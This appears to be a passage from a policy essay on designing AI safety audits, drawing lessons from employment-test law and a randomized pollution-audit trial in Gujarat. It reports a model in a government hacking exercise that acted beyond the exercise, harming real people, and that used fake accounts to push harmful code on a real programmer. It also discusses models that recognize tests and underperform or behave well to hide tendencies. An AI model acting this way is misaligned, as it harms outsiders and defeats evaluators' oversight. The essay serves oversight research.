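Clean test results provide less reassurance than they seem to. If a model behaves well in all of n independent runs, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Forty-three clean runs would rule out failure rates above about 7%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean runs under conditions resembling real use. Auditors assessing the risk of rare disasters therefore depend on arguments about how a disaster could happen and what would stop it, which are harder for a judge or a member of the public to check than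 an impact ratio.

Evaluators can measure how often less serious misconduct occurs. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The figure applies only to that exercise, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without the safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models. Evaluators could still track such rates from one model to the next if they kept the conditions the same.

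### Nobody in the position of a rejected applicant

Much of what the public knows about bad employment tests came from lawsuits. A Duke Power vice president had to testify about why the company adopted its tests, and Albemarle Paper had to show its study to the other side's experts. Once applicants showed that a test had a disparate impact, the employer had to justify it.

The people an AI catastrophe would harm can't be identified in advance, and they have no comparable, well-tested way to make a developer prove that its model is safe. An employer that lost a testing case could hire the people it had wrongly rejected and give them back pay. After an AI catastrophe, victims might win compensation in a lawsuit, but the lawsuit would come too late to prevent the harm, as the audit is meant to do.

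Without plaintiffs, an audit needs someone else to make the developer disclose its evidence. Governments could do this, but so far much of the detailed criticism has come from evaluators the developers invited.

### Models that recognize a test

Job applicants also behave differently when someone is testing them. They try harder than they might on an ordinary day, and they can guess which answers an integrity test rewards. Sackett and colleagues distinguished between what people can do at their best and how they usually work. AI auditors need to see a model's best effort when they test for dangerous abilities, and its usual conduct when they test for misalignment. A model that recognizes a test could do badly on purpose to hide an ability, or behave well to hide a bad tendency.

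This is already affecting how people interpret results. XenoSpectrum (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* that, during the AISI exercise, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push a real programmer to accept harmful code. In tests by both Anthropic and AISI, no other model behaved as aggressively, but the two organizations disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Improved training would mean the newer models are safer, while greater awareness could mean that only their scores improved.

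Researchers sometimes look for signs of this awareness in a model's written reasoning. In one set of simulated deployments, researchers at Anthropic found such signs in some runs and chose their main case studies from runs without them. They warned that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness, because a model may recognize a test without saying so in its reasoning.

More realistic tests help, but they can cause harm. AISI's exercise was informative partly because the model could reach the real internet, but that access also let it harass a real developer. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests. This precaution is sensible, but it may make the tests easier for a model to recognize.

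## Which audit rules would resist ossification, gaming and capture?

The best-supported rule is that audited companies should not choose or pay their own auditors. A randomized trial of pollution audits in India tested a version of this rule, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Support for the other proposals is weaker and comes mostly from what went wrong with employment tests.

### Paying auditors from a common pool

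Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, under rules that were strict on paper. The state's pollution regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

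Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to it for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
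- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new system. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so better incentives, rather than better auditors, seem to explain the change.

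The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 of a standard deviation on average, and nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties for small violations, but when it found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. Accurate audits changed the plants' behavior because the regulator acted on bad results. New York City's law on hiring software does not provide for action on bad results, so honest auditors alone would probably achieve less there.

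The trial cannot show which part of the package mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They warned that the results might fade after two years if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

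Employment testing had the same conflict of interest when publishers studied their own tests. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* observes that auditors under New York's law have reason to meet only the minimum rules on independence. A common pool would suit that law because several firms already do the calculations, and the city could charge vendors a fee and assign the auditors itself.

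A pool would be harder to run for the most advanced AI models because few organizations can evaluate them, and each auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases. A pool also fails if the agency in charge wants the product to succeed. The Employment Service had this conflict of interest with the GATB, which it both promoted and vouched for.

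### Should evaluators need a license?

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, the government would license and oversee independent organizations that check the largest AI developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Fathom, a group that supports the bill, says the bill sets one standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and lets competing verifiers develop their own tests. The government could revoke a verifier's license if its work proved unreliable.

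In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of catastrophe.

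Anthropic's draft AI safety bill required no license. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) pointed out that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the provision overriding state laws, and its head of federal affairs suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

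The Gujarat trial supports Bullock's prediction, since auditors there sold reports for less than the cost of the measurements. But those auditors were certified, so a license alone would not have solved the problem. A ban on payments that depend on the result would not have solved it either, because a company could still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. The FRONTIER Act would leave verifiers with the same incentive to be lenient if developers could choose among them. Its success would then depend on whether the government was willing to revoke licenses.

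*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a body like the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. It would accredit AI auditors, fine them for serious violations and publish analysis of the market. It could also check an auditor's work by having a second auditor repeat the audit with the same access. Gujarat's old system lacked such rechecks. Under the American system, however, public companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

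None of these proposals had become law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). President Trump remained opposed to regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

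### Making good numbers harder to fake

An audit of selection rates should also report whether the tool predicts job performance. Suppose one vendor's software has an impact ratio of 0.98 and a validity coefficient of zero, while another's has an impact ratio of 0.82 and a validity coefficient of 0.30. A New York audit would make the first product look better. Publishing both numbers would let employers and applicants see that only the second predicts job performance.

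The history of testing suggests that vendors should bear most of the cost of this evidence. Many employers in the 1970s dropped their tests rather than pay to validate them, but a vendor can combine data from many customers. Vendors should also have to describe the criterion, so that outsiders can look for biased ratings.

For advanced AI models, the matching question is whether a test could have detected the danger. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that a fixed limit on a risk score encourages developers to get as close to it as they can. They also note that published test questions can end up in a model's training data. Evaluators should therefore keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

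Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to report failures that the developer fixes before release. Otherwise a developer can use the audit to learn what to patch and then publish only the final pass. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing an audit by luck. If the developer submits ten slightly different versions that are no safer, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

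Companies may respond by hiding failed audits, as some of New York's employers reportedly did. A regulator could make this harder by requiring auditors to register each audit before starting it. An audit with no published result would then be visible.

Rechecks work best when auditors file many reports. With a 20% recheck rate like Gujarat's, an auditor who files ten false reports has about an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked, compared with 36% for an auditor who files two. Regulators could recheck a sample of hiring audits, but should probably recheck every important audit of an advanced model, since there are so few. They could rerun some tests on released models without telling the developer. For unreleased models, they would need a legal right of access.

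A public registry of studies would help outsiders find errors that neither the auditor nor the regulator noticed. The National Academies' review of the GATB depended on data from such studies. Because missing reports limited what the committee could explain, a registry should hold each study's methods as well as its results. New York keeps no such registry of its bias audits.

Confidentiality is the main obstacle. *Outsider Oversight* warns that nondisclosure agreements can let audited companies choose which findings the public sees. Manheim and colleagues would make the agreements public so that readers know what an auditor may not discuss. For the underlying records, regulators could follow the European Union's law on online platforms, which, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes, gives researchers special access to data and systems. They could publish methods and totals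 while giving sensitive records only to approved researchers.

### Keeping the rules up to date

A common proposal is to put an audit's purpose in a law and its methods in a technical annex that an agency can change without new legislation. American testing law already worked roughly this way, because the agencies could have rewritten the 1978 Guidelines without Congress, but deadlock kept them from doing so. To avoid the same deadlock, an annex needs a single agency in charge and a deadline for reviewing both the science and the paperwork.

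An expiry date for the whole standard is riskier, because opponents would only have to wait for the rules to lapse. It would be safer to keep the old rules in force until the agency adopts new ones, and to require it to explain publicly any missed deadline. Expiry dates are better suited to individual audits. New York's bias audits are valid for a year, and an audit of an advanced model should also lapse when the developer gives the model important new tools.

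Faster updates can also spread mistakes, and might have put Hunter's validity estimates into federal rules. Disclosure requirements, such as the Guidelines' rule on reporting uncorrected correlations, should therefore stay in place even as methods change.

Manheim and colleagues argue that someone must keep revising audit methods, and that publishing more one-off standards could do harm by adding to a confusing and outdated collection. They note that ChatGPT gained new models and image abilities within about a year. In early 2023, programmers also began connecting copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, which earlier audits had not tested for. They propose a standing board that would develop audit methods, answer questions about new cases and include the public as well as industry. Accounting already has such a board, which issues guidance when new questions arise.

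Nobody has yet shown that a board like this would work for AI. The psychologists' societies kept their standards current, but the profession still overestimated the validity of ability tests. Manheim and colleagues concede that a board would not by itself prevent regulatory capture.

The closest American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that would be established in law by a bill the House Science Committee approved in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Anthropic's draft would have been less flexible. Hashim notes that it did not allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Because it also overrode state laws on advanced AI, only Congress could have made the rules stricter.

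One argument for limiting an agency's power is that officials could use broad discretion to punish a company they dislike. Hashim thought Anthropic was protecting itself after the executive branch had targeted it. Agencies can also reverse themselves when the government changes, as the EEOC did on disparate impact. Fixed terms for board members would help only if presidents respected them, and the president removed two EEOC commissioners in 2025.

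### What the critics get right

Small firms would pay proportionally more for audits. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by covering only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, with further duties above $5 billion, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. For hiring software, a city could make the vendor pay for one thorough study and ask each employer only for its own selection rates. Electric utilities ran similar cooperative studies, but this approach would also show how the tool affected each company's applicants.

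There may not be enough qualified auditors. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of whole AI systems and found that over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be. More than 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals. A government that required thorough audits of every system now would probably get many superficial ones, so it should begin with the riskiest systems. A shortage also weakens random assignment, because a regulator with only two competent evaluators has few to choose from.

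Detailed rules can keep poor methods in use, as the psychologists warned in the 1970s. Manheim and colleagues prefer broad principles with some minimum rules, but vague wording makes it easier for companies to avoid the law, as New York's definition of a covered tool did. Lawmakers should therefore be precise about who must have an audit and what they must publish, and more flexible about how auditors test.

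Lawsuits can check companies even when regulators lack enthusiasm. They forced Duke Power and Albemarle Paper to defend their tests, and *Mobley v. Workday* may force a software vendor to do the same. Farley and Lansang (2025) argue instead for mandatory audits by professional auditors under government oversight. Hiring probably needs both, because rejected applicants need audit data to sue. Lawsuits are much less useful against catastrophic risks. They also give companies a reason to hide bad results, which is another argument for registering audits before they start.

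The table matches each failure with the rule that addresses it most directly.

| Failure | Employment testing | AI counterpart | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ossification | Agencies left the 1978 Guidelines unrevised for decades | Tests and safety evidence become outdated within months | One responsible body, review deadlines and audits that expire |
| Gaming the measure | Employers could satisfy the four-fifths rule with a test that predicted little | Bias audits ignore whether hiring software works | Report validity alongside selection rates |
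| Gaming by selective reporting | Nassau's designers picked from 25 trial tests after seeing applicants' results | Developers can test many versions and publish the best | Register audits in advance, publish failures and recheck results |
| Capture | Publishers studied their own tests, and the Employment Service promoted the GATB it vouched for | Vendors choose and pay their auditors, and developers control evaluators' access | Assign auditors independently, pay them from a common pool and guarantee access |
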